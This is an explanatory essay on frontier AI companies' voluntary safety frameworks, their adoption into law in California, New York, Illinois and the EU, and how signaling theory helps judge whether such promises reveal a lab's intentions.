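# What voluntary AI safety frameworks reveal about the companies that write them, and what is lost or gained when law requires them

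## What is a safety framework, and how did it come to be required by law?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will look for catastrophic dangers in its own models and what it will do if it finds them. The companies that write these documents train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People in the field usually call these companies labs, although most are large businesses with products to sell. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, when no law required it to. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have rules that call for them.

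Safety frameworks deal with very large dangers. The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) focused on thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses almost the same figures. The frameworks mostly exclude bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy, which labs deal with elsewhere.

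### What a framework contains

Under a safety framework, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model if it needs time to build them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls this an "if-then commitment" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Nobody knew in 2023 whether the next model would be dangerous, but people who disagreed about that could still agree on what should happen if it was.

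To write such a rule, a lab first has to choose which risks to cover. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compared the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the three most common risks were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each risk, the lab then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it commits to stronger safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, restrict how people use the model. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the lab's filters.

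The frameworks differ more on what happens if the safeguards are not ready in time. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or deploying models until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's first policy had the clearest one. The company would pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures, and it would manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework gave the company more discretion because, as Karnofsky pointed out, it could either put a model on hold or "implement additional protocols". METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

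A lab may also include an escape clause, which lets it relax its safeguards, usually if competitors do not match them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change adds no meaningful risk overall, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2023 clause was much narrower. It covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and Anthropic promised to consult governments before using it.

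The frameworks also set rules on who decides. At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), stated more explicitly that leadership could act without the group and that the board could reverse leadership's decisions. Anthropic put a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out its policy and left changes to the text to its board. Both companies want to sell their models, and both rely on their own staff to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

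### One rule, step by step

OpenAI's 2025 rule on biological weapons is among the clearest. The "if" is a threshold called High, which a model reaches when it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. The "then" is that OpenAI must have security controls of a certain standard and, before it releases the model to outsiders, safeguards against misuse as well. A higher threshold, called Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that can do the whole engineering job without human help. If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

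Karnofsky explains why meeting a similar rule takes both filters and security. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. Even perfect refusals would offer little protection if somebody else got the model's weights, because that person could train the refusals away.

It is hard to test whether a model would help untrained people make and release a weapon. The ideal experiment would have two groups attempt it, one with the model and one without, and count the successes. Nobody can run that experiment, so labs use substitutes. OpenAI tests its models on five stages of the process, from the first idea to release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. It aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.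 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group compares the scores with thresholds the company set beforehand, and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or reviews by outside experts. It then makes a judgement based on all the evidence rather than any single score.

A model may also pass a threshold halfway through training. To catch this, Anthropic decided in 2023 to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. It also aimed to set the warning levels low enough to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute before a model became dangerous.

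Companies have already acted on rules of this sort. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. The labs could no longer show that the models were safe, which is a weaker finding than showing that they were dangerous, and the labs themselves had to decide how much doubt was too much. The report also notes that the field has no clear method for defining an acceptable level of risk or for linking a given ability to that level. An outsider who reads "meaningful help to a novice" therefore cannot tell in advance exactly how much help a lab will count as meaningful.

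### From one company to twelve

The idea came from METR, which in 2023 was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic published first, on 19 September, and thanked ARC Evals for originating the approach. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared a week later. METR wanted a policy to name the test results that would make further progress unsafe, the protections the lab needed in the meantime, and the procedures for catching warning signs early. It also wanted labs to say whether they were prepared to pause, and to give outsiders a way to check that they kept their commitments.

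Other companies soon followed. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six that published outlines of their policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit Britain hosted in November 2023: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. OpenAI released the beta version of its framework on 18 December, acknowledging responsible scaling policies and inviting the rest of the industry to do something similar. Google DeepMind had published its own framework by the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

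The practice became close to an industry norm at the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), every signatory without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company's framework would state the point at which a severe risk became intolerable. The companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that point.

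Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. The twelve frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 all come from this group, and more than half of them date from that year. Ten of the twelve belong to original signatories, so six of the sixteen had not delivered what they had promised. Signing was voluntary, and in effect companies could also choose whether to keep the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute among those that had published nothing at the time of writing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

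Companies adopted "voluntary" frameworks under different degrees of outside pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to a British government initiative, described the company's policy as one it was "unilaterally adopting". A company that first published a framework in 2025 after signing a public commitment to two governments was fulfilling that commitment alongside most of its competitors. The law required neither company to act, but a refusal would have been far more conspicuous in 2025 than in September 2023.

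### What the designers wanted

Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he described his original hopes for safety frameworks, speaking only for himself. He hoped they would motivate work inside the company, since a lab that had called it unsafe to train a certain model without certain safeguards would try hard to get them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. He also wanted to try out practices that law could later adopt. Lawmakers could treat what companies already did as a floor if political will was strong, and otherwise the voluntary practices might be the best available. Finally, he wanted shared knowledge of the risks, with tests tied to specific accounts of how harm could occur, so that people could tell whether models were becoming dangerous.

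METR's 2023 text supports much of this. METR had the same hope that labs would move from general talk of caution to a list of protections in order of urgency. It also hoped that the staff who had run the tests would help regulators, who would probably want higher standards than companies had set for themselves.

A framework can serve each of these aims without signaling the company's intentions. Fear of embarrassment works on a cynical company as well as on a sincere one, as long as somebody is watching. A regulator can learn what a filter costs and how often it fails from a lab that built it for show. An honest test result is informative about the model whatever the lab's motives for running the test.

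However, METR wrote in its original proposal that adopting such a policy "should ideally be a strong and reliable signal" of how likely a developer was to notice danger and react appropriately. This sentence comes straight after a list of components that included ways for outsiders to verify compliance, so METR seems to have been thinking of thorough policies, not just any published policy.

Karnofsky's recollection of the original aims matches the written record least well on the pause commitment. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and METR's proposal did include an escape clause for labs whose rivals rushed ahead. But he was defending a revision he had pushed for, in which Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, and his account of the original aims helps that defense. In 2023 Anthropic had called the commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy,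 so outsiders who read the first policy as evidence of the company's character were relying on Anthropic's own description. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to come away thinking the company had bound itself to stop, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

### From voluntary policy to law

The designers did not think voluntary policies would be enough. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content, argued in 2023 that such policies were no substitute for regulation. He argued that some companies would never adopt one, that those that did would lack adequate oversight, and that the public should demand more safety than developers would choose to provide. He thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold but would still leave a lot of it, and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

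Christiano supported having the policies anyway because he predicted that labs that tried out precautions would make good regulation easier. Lawmakers would have working practices to examine, and the public would have a definite text to criticise. He said he would have had serious reservations if he had believed the opposite. Some critics did, fearing that governments would simply enforce the labs' own scheme, which would create an appearance of safety and crowd out stricter rules. Because of this worry, METR edited its proposal a month after publication so that nobody would read it as an alternative to law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, took a similar view when he welcomed the Seoul commitments, saying that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

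Governments have now adopted those measures, building on documents that labs had already written. Turning a voluntary practice into a legal requirement is called codification. Under California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers, among other things, its capability thresholds. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. In the European Union, labs that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act commit to defining measurable tiers of risk for their models. Most of the vocabulary in these rules was already in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

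Requiring safety frameworks by law changes what outsiders can infer from the fact that a lab has one. When publishing a framework was voluntary, a lab's choice might have revealed something about how seriously it took the risks. The first question is whether it did, and the second is what outsiders can still know about a lab's intentions once the law requires it to publish.

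## When does a promise reveal anything about the one who makes it?

Labs that take catastrophic risk seriously will say so, and so will labs that don't, once they notice that customers, regulators and job applicants like to read it. Economists and political scientists have spent half a century studying situations in which one party knows something about itself that another wants to know, and has a reason to distort the truth. Their answer, roughly, is that a statement is informative only if those for whom it is false would rather not make it.

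### Talk that costs nothing

Game theorists call a promise cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. Cheap talk can still carry some information. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analysed a sender with private knowledge and a receiver whose decision affects them both. It proved that when their interests differ, the sender in equilibrium (where neither could do better by behaving differently) reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

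Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its next model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. A regulator cannot see the number and has to choose how strict to be on the same scale. The regulator wants strictness to match the danger, the lab wants it 0.1 lower, and each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the strictness it wants and the strictness chosen. The lab cannot credibly report the exact number. If the regulator took reports at face value, a lab at 0.6 would report 0.5, the regulator would learn to add 0.1, and the lab would learn to lower its report further. But the lab can credibly send one of two messages, "below 0.7" or "above 0.7". The regulator responds with the middle of the range, 0.35 or 0.85. A lab at exactly 0.7 would like a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so no lab gains by sending the wrong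 message. If the lab wants strictness 0.25 lower, no message is informative and the regulator learns nothing.

More generally, Crawford and Sobel showed that talk becomes more informative as the sender's and receiver's preferences grow more alike. A sender can reveal everything if it wants exactly what the receiver wants, but nothing if it wants the exact opposite, as lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain.

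Cheap talk reveals less about a lab's intentions than about the danger of its model. In the example, a lab with a very dangerous model wants a fairly strict regulator, and this shared interest gives its word some credibility. But careful and careless labs both want outsiders to think they are careful, so both will say whatever persuades people.

Some of what labs publish is harder to fake than the rest. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes a range with cheap talk at one end and facts that a speaker can withhold but cannot falsify at the other. In between are statements that a speaker can falsify at some cost. A test result that outsiders can reproduce is close to a fact that cannot be falsified, while a sentence about the company's values is close to cheap talk. Nobody can check a promise about next year on the day the lab makes it, so its credibility has to come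 from what it costs the lab.

### Why the cost has to differ

Cost alone is not enough, because a costly signal does not distinguish between people who are all equally willing to send it. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, modeled employers who cannot tell good applicants from bad ones and look at their education instead. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and it teaches nothing useful on the job. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. If they require 1.5 units, the less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so they do not get the education. The more productive workers spend 0.75 for the same raise, so they do. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups in this way, and employers can then tell them apart by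 their education.

The same model also has pooling equilibria, in which both groups make the same choice, so the choice carries no information about them. Suppose half the workers belong to each group, and employers pay the average, 1.5, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Everyone gets the 0.4 units, because it costs both groups less than the extra 0.5 they earn. Spence concluded that a job requirement can persist even when employers learn nothing from it, because any worker who alone skips it is worse off. A lab that published its first framework in 2025, when a refusal would have been conspicuous, may have been in a similar position.

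Spence also found that signaling can fail when the available steps are too far apart. If workers can buy only one unit of education or three, one unit is too little to deter the weaker group, and three cost the abler group more than the raise is worth. Labs may face a similar gap between publishing a document, which takes little effort, and halting a training run, which means giving up a great deal. A sincere lab therefore has to look for an intermediate step that an insincere lab would not find worth copying.

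### Two labs decide whether to sign

The same reasoning applies to a commitment to pause. Suppose there are two labs, with invented numbers. The committed lab would want to stop anyway if its model were dangerous and its safeguards were not ready, so its net loss from a pause is only 4, the lost business minus the value it places on the harm avoided. The indifferent lab counts only the lost business, so it loses 20. Either lab gains 3 if outsiders believe it is careful. Let p be the probability that a pause comes due because a model crosses a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready. A lab signs if its expected loss, p times its loss from a pause, is less than 3.

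| Chance of a pause (p) | Cost of breaking the promise | Committed lab expects to pay | Indifferent lab expects to pay | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | prohibitive | 2 | 10 | committed lab only |
| 0.05 | prohibitive | 0.2 | 1 | both |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | both |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | both |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | committed lab only |
| 0.8 | prohibitive | 3.2 | 16 | neither |

When p is 0.5 and there is no way out, the commitment works as a costly signal, which is informative because an insincere actor would lose more by sending it than it could gain. When p is 0.05, both labs sign. The indifferent lab is no more careful than before, but it doesn't expect to have to do what it promises. The promise is worded the same in both cases, so an outsider who reads only the text cannot tell which case applies.

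An easy exit has the same effect as a remote trigger. Suppose p is 0.5 again, but a lab can leave the promise and lose only 1 in reputation, by using an escape clause or by rewriting the policy before the pause comes due. Losing 1 is better than losing 4 or 20, so both labs, even the committed one, plan to leave rather than pause. Both then expect to lose 0.5, and both sign.

The indifferent lab will break its promise whenever a breach costs less than the 20 it would lose by pausing. In that case its expected cost of signing is p times the cost of a breach, and this has to exceed 3 to keep the lab from signing. A breach therefore has to cost more than 3 divided by p, so a rarer trigger needs a harsher penalty: more than 6 at p of 0.5, and more than 15 at p of 0.2. Below p of 0.15, no penalty keeps the lab from signing, because it can carry out the pause in full and still come out ahead on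 average.

If a breach costs 5, both labs sign, so outsiders cannot tell from the signatures which lab is committed. They can tell when the pause comes due, because the committed lab pauses at a cost of 4, while the indifferent lab breaks its promise to avoid a cost of 20. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can choose to send, from indices, which they cannot alter, and notes that a person's past record is unalterable in retrospect. A lab's record of keeping or breaking an earlier promise is therefore an index.

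A promise can also change what a lab does without revealing anything about it. If a lab loses 30 by breaching and p is 0.05, both labs sign and both would pause. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observes that scholars of international relations had often confused commitment, which binds an actor, with signaling, which shows what the actor was already like. Commitment might be enough for people who care only whether dangerous models get built, but people who want to know how a lab will behave where it has promised nothing need the signal.

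The reward of 3 would probably not stay fixed. The employers in Spence's model revise their beliefs as they see how their recruits turn out. Similarly, if every lab signs, an observant audience should stop giving credit for signing. Labs would keep signing because any lab that stopped would stand out.

### Four ways to pay

A lab loses nothing on the day it makes a pause commitment. It is penalised later, and only if it breaks the promise, an arrangement political scientists call tied hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) contrasts this with sunk costs, which the signaler bears immediately and regardless of what happens later. The paper is about state leaders, who can tie their hands by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning, or sink costs by mobilising troops.

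In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. He found it puzzling that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not operate in every real case. For labs, part of the explanation may be that a lab drafts its own promise and can choose one it would lose little by breaking.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two kinds differ both in when the signaler incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the signaler does next. That leaves two more combinations. Instalment costs come later regardless of what the signaler does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory. Reducible costs come immediately, but the signaler can offset them by keeping its word. Someone who packs a suitcase before threatening to move out incurs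 a reducible cost, as did President Kennedy when he evacuated military families from Guantanamo during the Cuban missile crisis. The evacuation would have done little to help win a war, but it would have made fighting one less painful.

Labs can incur all four kinds of cost, and most safety measures combine more than one. The money a lab has already spent hiring and training a security team is a sunk cost, and the team's future salaries are instalment costs. Holding enough cash to survive a pause, as Anthropic said in 2023 that it would, is a reducible cost, because the cash is most useful to a lab that expects to pause.

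Reducible costs can make a promise informative when it would otherwise reveal nothing. In the earlier case where p is 0.5 and a breach costs 5, both labs sign. Suppose that outsiders now believe only labs that also spend 1, visibly and in advance, on preparations that halve the cost of a pause. The committed lab spends 1 on preparations and expects to pay half of 2 for the pause, for a total of 2, the same as before, so it still signs. The indifferent lab still plans to break the promise, because a breach costs 5 and even the halved pause would cost it 10. It therefore gains nothing from the preparations themselves. It would spend 1 on them and expect to pay half of 5 for the breach, for a total of 3.5. Being believed is worth only 3, so it does not sign.

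All this assumes that the audience reasons as game theory predicts. Quek tested that assumption in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read about a country that threatened war over territory and sent one of the four kinds of signal, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. All four kinds of signal made the threat more credible at a cost of 10, but only the reducible kind did at a cost of 2. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it. He also cites a historical study by Marc Trachtenberg, which examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that fear of punishment at home had been crucial in any of them.

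The experiments suggest that a small sacrifice may persuade nobody, even where theory predicts that it should, though they tested online volunteers judging imaginary countries rather than regulators judging labs. Trachtenberg's finding is especially worrying for pause commitments, which depend on an audience that notices a breach and punishes it.

### The delay of Claude

Two works applied these ideas to AI companies in 2023. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* argued that "AI policy interventions" are often demands for particular signals. In October, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds of cost to governments and companies in *Decoding Intentions*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

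CSET classified public commitments to test models as tied hands, investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, long-running verification of AI systems as an instalment cost, and investment in interpretable models as a reducible cost. It defined costly signals as statements or actions that cost the sender something if they back down. That definition fits tied hands well. But it leaves out Spence's condition that the cost must be higher for insincere senders, so it counts the indifferent lab that signs at p of 0.05 as sending a costly signal.

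In their case study of companies, the researchers compared two decisions that went beyond public statements. OpenAI published a "system card", a document about a model's risks and the company's tests for them, alongside its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Anthropic delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude. The researchers judged the delay more favourably. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they wrote that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur. They classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost, and argued that Anthropic's motive was to promote good norms in the industry rather than to win the money back later.

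Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but delayed its release to do safety research, according to Daily Sabah. It released the model in March 2023, some months after ChatGPT had become the market leader. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2026 that the company had feared setting off an arms race and that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026).

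The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than any document, since an indifferent lab with a product to sell would normally sell it. But three things weaken that evidence. First, only the cost that Anthropic expected in 2022 can reveal its intentions, and hardly anyone then foresaw how much a popular chatbot would be worth. Amodei described the cost as high in hindsight, and he benefits if people believe him. Second, Anthropic could have ended the delay at any time. Quek warns that instalments the sender can stop paying need some other commitment behind them to be credible, and Anthropic had made none in public. Third, Anthropic may have earned some of the money back. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) reports that the company's reputation for safety was helping it win over large businesses. Even if Anthropic didn't plan this, once other companies have seen that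 restraint can be profitable, the next lab to show restraint gives weaker evidence of its motives.

The comparison caused a quarrel at OpenAI, because Toner sat on the company's board. According to Futurism, The New York Times saw an email in which chief executive Sam Altman reprimanded her and wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner said in 2024 that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and described the discussions as a normal and healthy debate. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he was back within five days. By Toner's account, the paper was one of several causes, and the board was already seriously discussing his removal when the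 quarrel began.

The episode suggests that being believed has real value, the 3 in the example, since the head of OpenAI thought that a few pages in an academic report praising a rival's caution could harm his company. There are reasons both to trust Toner's comparison and to be wary of it. She knew OpenAI from the inside and had nothing obvious to gain by praising a competitor, but she had also come to distrust the man who ran it. She and Tasha McCauley, another former director, later argued in The Economist that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", a more pessimistic view than the delay of Claude alone would suggest.

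### What else a promise could show

In the worked example, the two labs differ only in how much they care. Real labs also differ in their beliefs about the risks, the skill of their engineers, their funding, and the size of their lead. Any of these differences can decide whether a lab signs, so outsiders have to work out which of them a signature reflects.

A lab's beliefs about the chance of a pause can reverse what signing reveals about its intentions. An indifferent lab that puts the chance at 0.1 expects to lose 2 and signs, while a committed lab that puts it at 0.8 expects to lose 3.2 and refuses. Anyone who took signing as a mark of good intentions would misjudge both labs, and would miss that the one that refused also took the danger more seriously.

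Competence matters because a lab has to pause only if its safeguards are late. Suppose an indifferent lab thinks it has an even chance of crossing a threshold, but its security engineers are so good that they will miss the deadline only one time in five. Its chance of a pause is then 0.1, so it signs. Outsiders can draw a useful inference from the signature, that the lab trusts its engineers, but they shouldn't treat it as evidence of the lab's motives.

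Commercial position may be the hardest factor to separate from intentions. A lab with a long lead and plenty of cash can stop for three months and still be ahead. If such a lab would lose 5 from a pause instead of 20, its expected loss at p of 0.5 is 2.5, and it signs however little it cares. A committed lab that is running out of money might lose 8 from the same pause, giving it an expected loss of 4, and refuse. The reward also differs between labs. If trust is worth 12 to a lab that sells mainly to banks and hospitals, that lab will sign even with an expected loss of 10. Spence saw the same thing in education, which stops sorting people if it is productive enough in its own right that everyone invests in it. Being rich does not always make a pause less harmful, since a lab with large sales has more to lose each week. But outsiders can often observe a lab's cash, customers and lead, and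 they should allow for these before they treat its promise as a sign of good intentions.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 can be read in several ways. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company slowed the release of its Astra model and paused some other work because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its framework. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. The contrast can suggest that OpenAI was more sincere, while Anthropic's account implies that Anthropic was more competent. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, called OpenAI's effort legitimate and added that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If so, staff were acting as the audience that punishes a broken promise. Both companies were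 also preparing to sell shares to the public. The event does at least show that triggers of this kind can come into play in practice. OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, so a lab that signed then could have thought p was very small.

A sincere lab may also decline to sign because it thinks the promise unwise. It might expect a pause to let a less careful rival take the lead, or believe that the tests that trigger the pause measure the wrong thing. It might also worry about being sued. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI down. The plaintiffs draw on the companies' public statements and quote Amodei, who had written that coordinating on pace would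 need an antitrust waiver. The suit concerns an alleged agreement, not the promises that each lab makes alone, but a cautious lawyer who read the complaint would probably still advise a lab to say less about when it would stop, and especially about how its plans depend on what its rivals do.

Some labs make sacrifices that nobody outside can see. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Zico Kolter, the chair of the company's safety committee, testified that the committee had used its power to delay model releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, counts this as limited evidence that the non-profit responsible for overseeing OpenAI is trying to do that job. The delays could not have influenced anyone's opinion of OpenAI while they were secret, so it is less likely that the company arranged them for show. Unplanned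 disclosures under oath can therefore be better evidence than a company's announcements, and CSET similarly points out that not all signals are intentional.

### Tests for the evidence

When a lab makes a promise, outsiders can look for answers to four questions.

- What did the lab pay when it made the promise? Delayed releases, security spending and staff moved from products to testing all count. Publishing a document costs almost nothing.
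- How likely was it, at the time, that the lab would have to act? A promise made when the lab's models were already scoring close to a threshold is worth more than one made when the threshold looked years away.
- What would the lab lose by breaking the promise? This depends on whether outsiders could detect a breach, on who would punish it, and on whether the lab could use an escape clause or rewrite the text first.
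- Could a lab that did not care have done the same? If labs with very different records and budgets all adopt similar wording, the wording does not separate them. If only one lab does something costly, its wealth, its lead and its customers are the first alternative explanations to check.

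## Do the published frameworks tell labs apart, and do labs keep to them?

The contents of the twelve frameworks do little to tell labs apart, because they are mostly the same. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and measures to protect model weights in eleven. Any clear difference between labs must therefore lie in how firmly each lab commits itself and whether it keeps its promises.

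### How firm the promises are

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing risks from AI, have compared the frameworks' wording in most detail. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scores all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether a lab has defined how much risk it will accept and whether outsiders check its security. The paper gives each framework a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with a reason for each score, and rates a firm promise higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

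Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. But they also calculated that a lab would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best wording that any of the twelve labs had used on each criterion.

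If labs risk little by making detailed commitments, it is odd that they have not copied each other's. Perhaps nobody rewards a lab for the details, or perhaps firm wording is risky because outsiders can catch a lab breaking it. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may also expose a company to legal liability. If risk is the reason, vague wording shows which promises a lab would rather not be held to. That need not mean bad faith, because a lab that intends to keep its promises has more reason than most to be careful about making them.

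Labs tend to word their most burdensome promises most loosely. No lab scored above 50% for its commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less. Elon Musk's company xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". No lab set a measurable standard for its filters, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Labs were more precise about security. Amazon described its measures over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards, but it would need most of them anyway for its large cloud business.

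Few labs promise to let anyone independent check their decisions. Seven of the twelve frameworks contain nothing on internal audits. Only Anthropic describes in any detail an executive in charge of these risks, and only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, clearly assign oversight to a board committee. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, commit to outside reviews about once a year, although Anthropic's reviewers check only whether it followed its procedures. No lab promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. That promise would be much riskier for a lab with something to hide than for one that expected good findings, so it is close to the intermediate step that a sincere lab should be looking for.

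Some of the most ambitious wording comes from companies not at the frontier. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which may explain part of its score. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with less capable models face less pressure to carry out their commitments, which makes it easier to publish ambitious ones. These companies have a small p, as in the earlier example, so strict promises place almost no burden on them.

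Two labs revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both weakened some commitments without explaining why. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately". By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing, and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils that would review decisions, and version 3.0, from September 2025, refers to an "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 also tied one threshold to a doubling of the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, while version 3.0 mentions only "historical rates". A company may write less and still do as much, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Without a stated reason, however, outsiders cannot tell a correction from a retreat. (Anthropic did give its reasons, at length,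 when it abandoned its pause commitment in 2026.)

Labs that published early wrote firmer frameworks, as we would expect if early publication revealed something about a lab. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published before the Seoul commitments of May 2024, average 29%, compared with 16% for the nine that came later. The difference is unlikely to be luck, since only three of the 220 ways to pick three labs from the twelve, including the actual one, give an average as high.

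But the gap could have causes other than motive. It comes from two of the three early labs, since the third, Google DeepMind, scored only 20%. All three build some of the most capable models, and all three had revised their frameworks by the time SaferAI scored them, so their scores reflect later work as well as early intentions. A fairer comparison would include only the five leading labs, which leaves Meta (21%) and xAI (16%) in the later group. Five labs are too few to separate the effects of good intentions from those of money, skill or practice.

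### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has an escape clause that depends on competitors, and labs' clauses differ in how much an outsider would see if a lab used one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI has to announce any such change publicly, but it judges for itself whether the other conditions hold. The clause has remained in place through several generations of models. OpenAI had not finished rewriting the framework by 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* still assessed the company's newest model against the existing thresholds.

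Google DeepMind's clause is less visible than OpenAI's. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 of its framework allows the company to use "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to justify releasing a model. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what is already available. Version 2.0 had no such provision. OpenAI treats a competitor's carelessness as a special event, while Google DeepMind can consider it in an ordinary release decision. Outsiders might never learn that it was the deciding factor.

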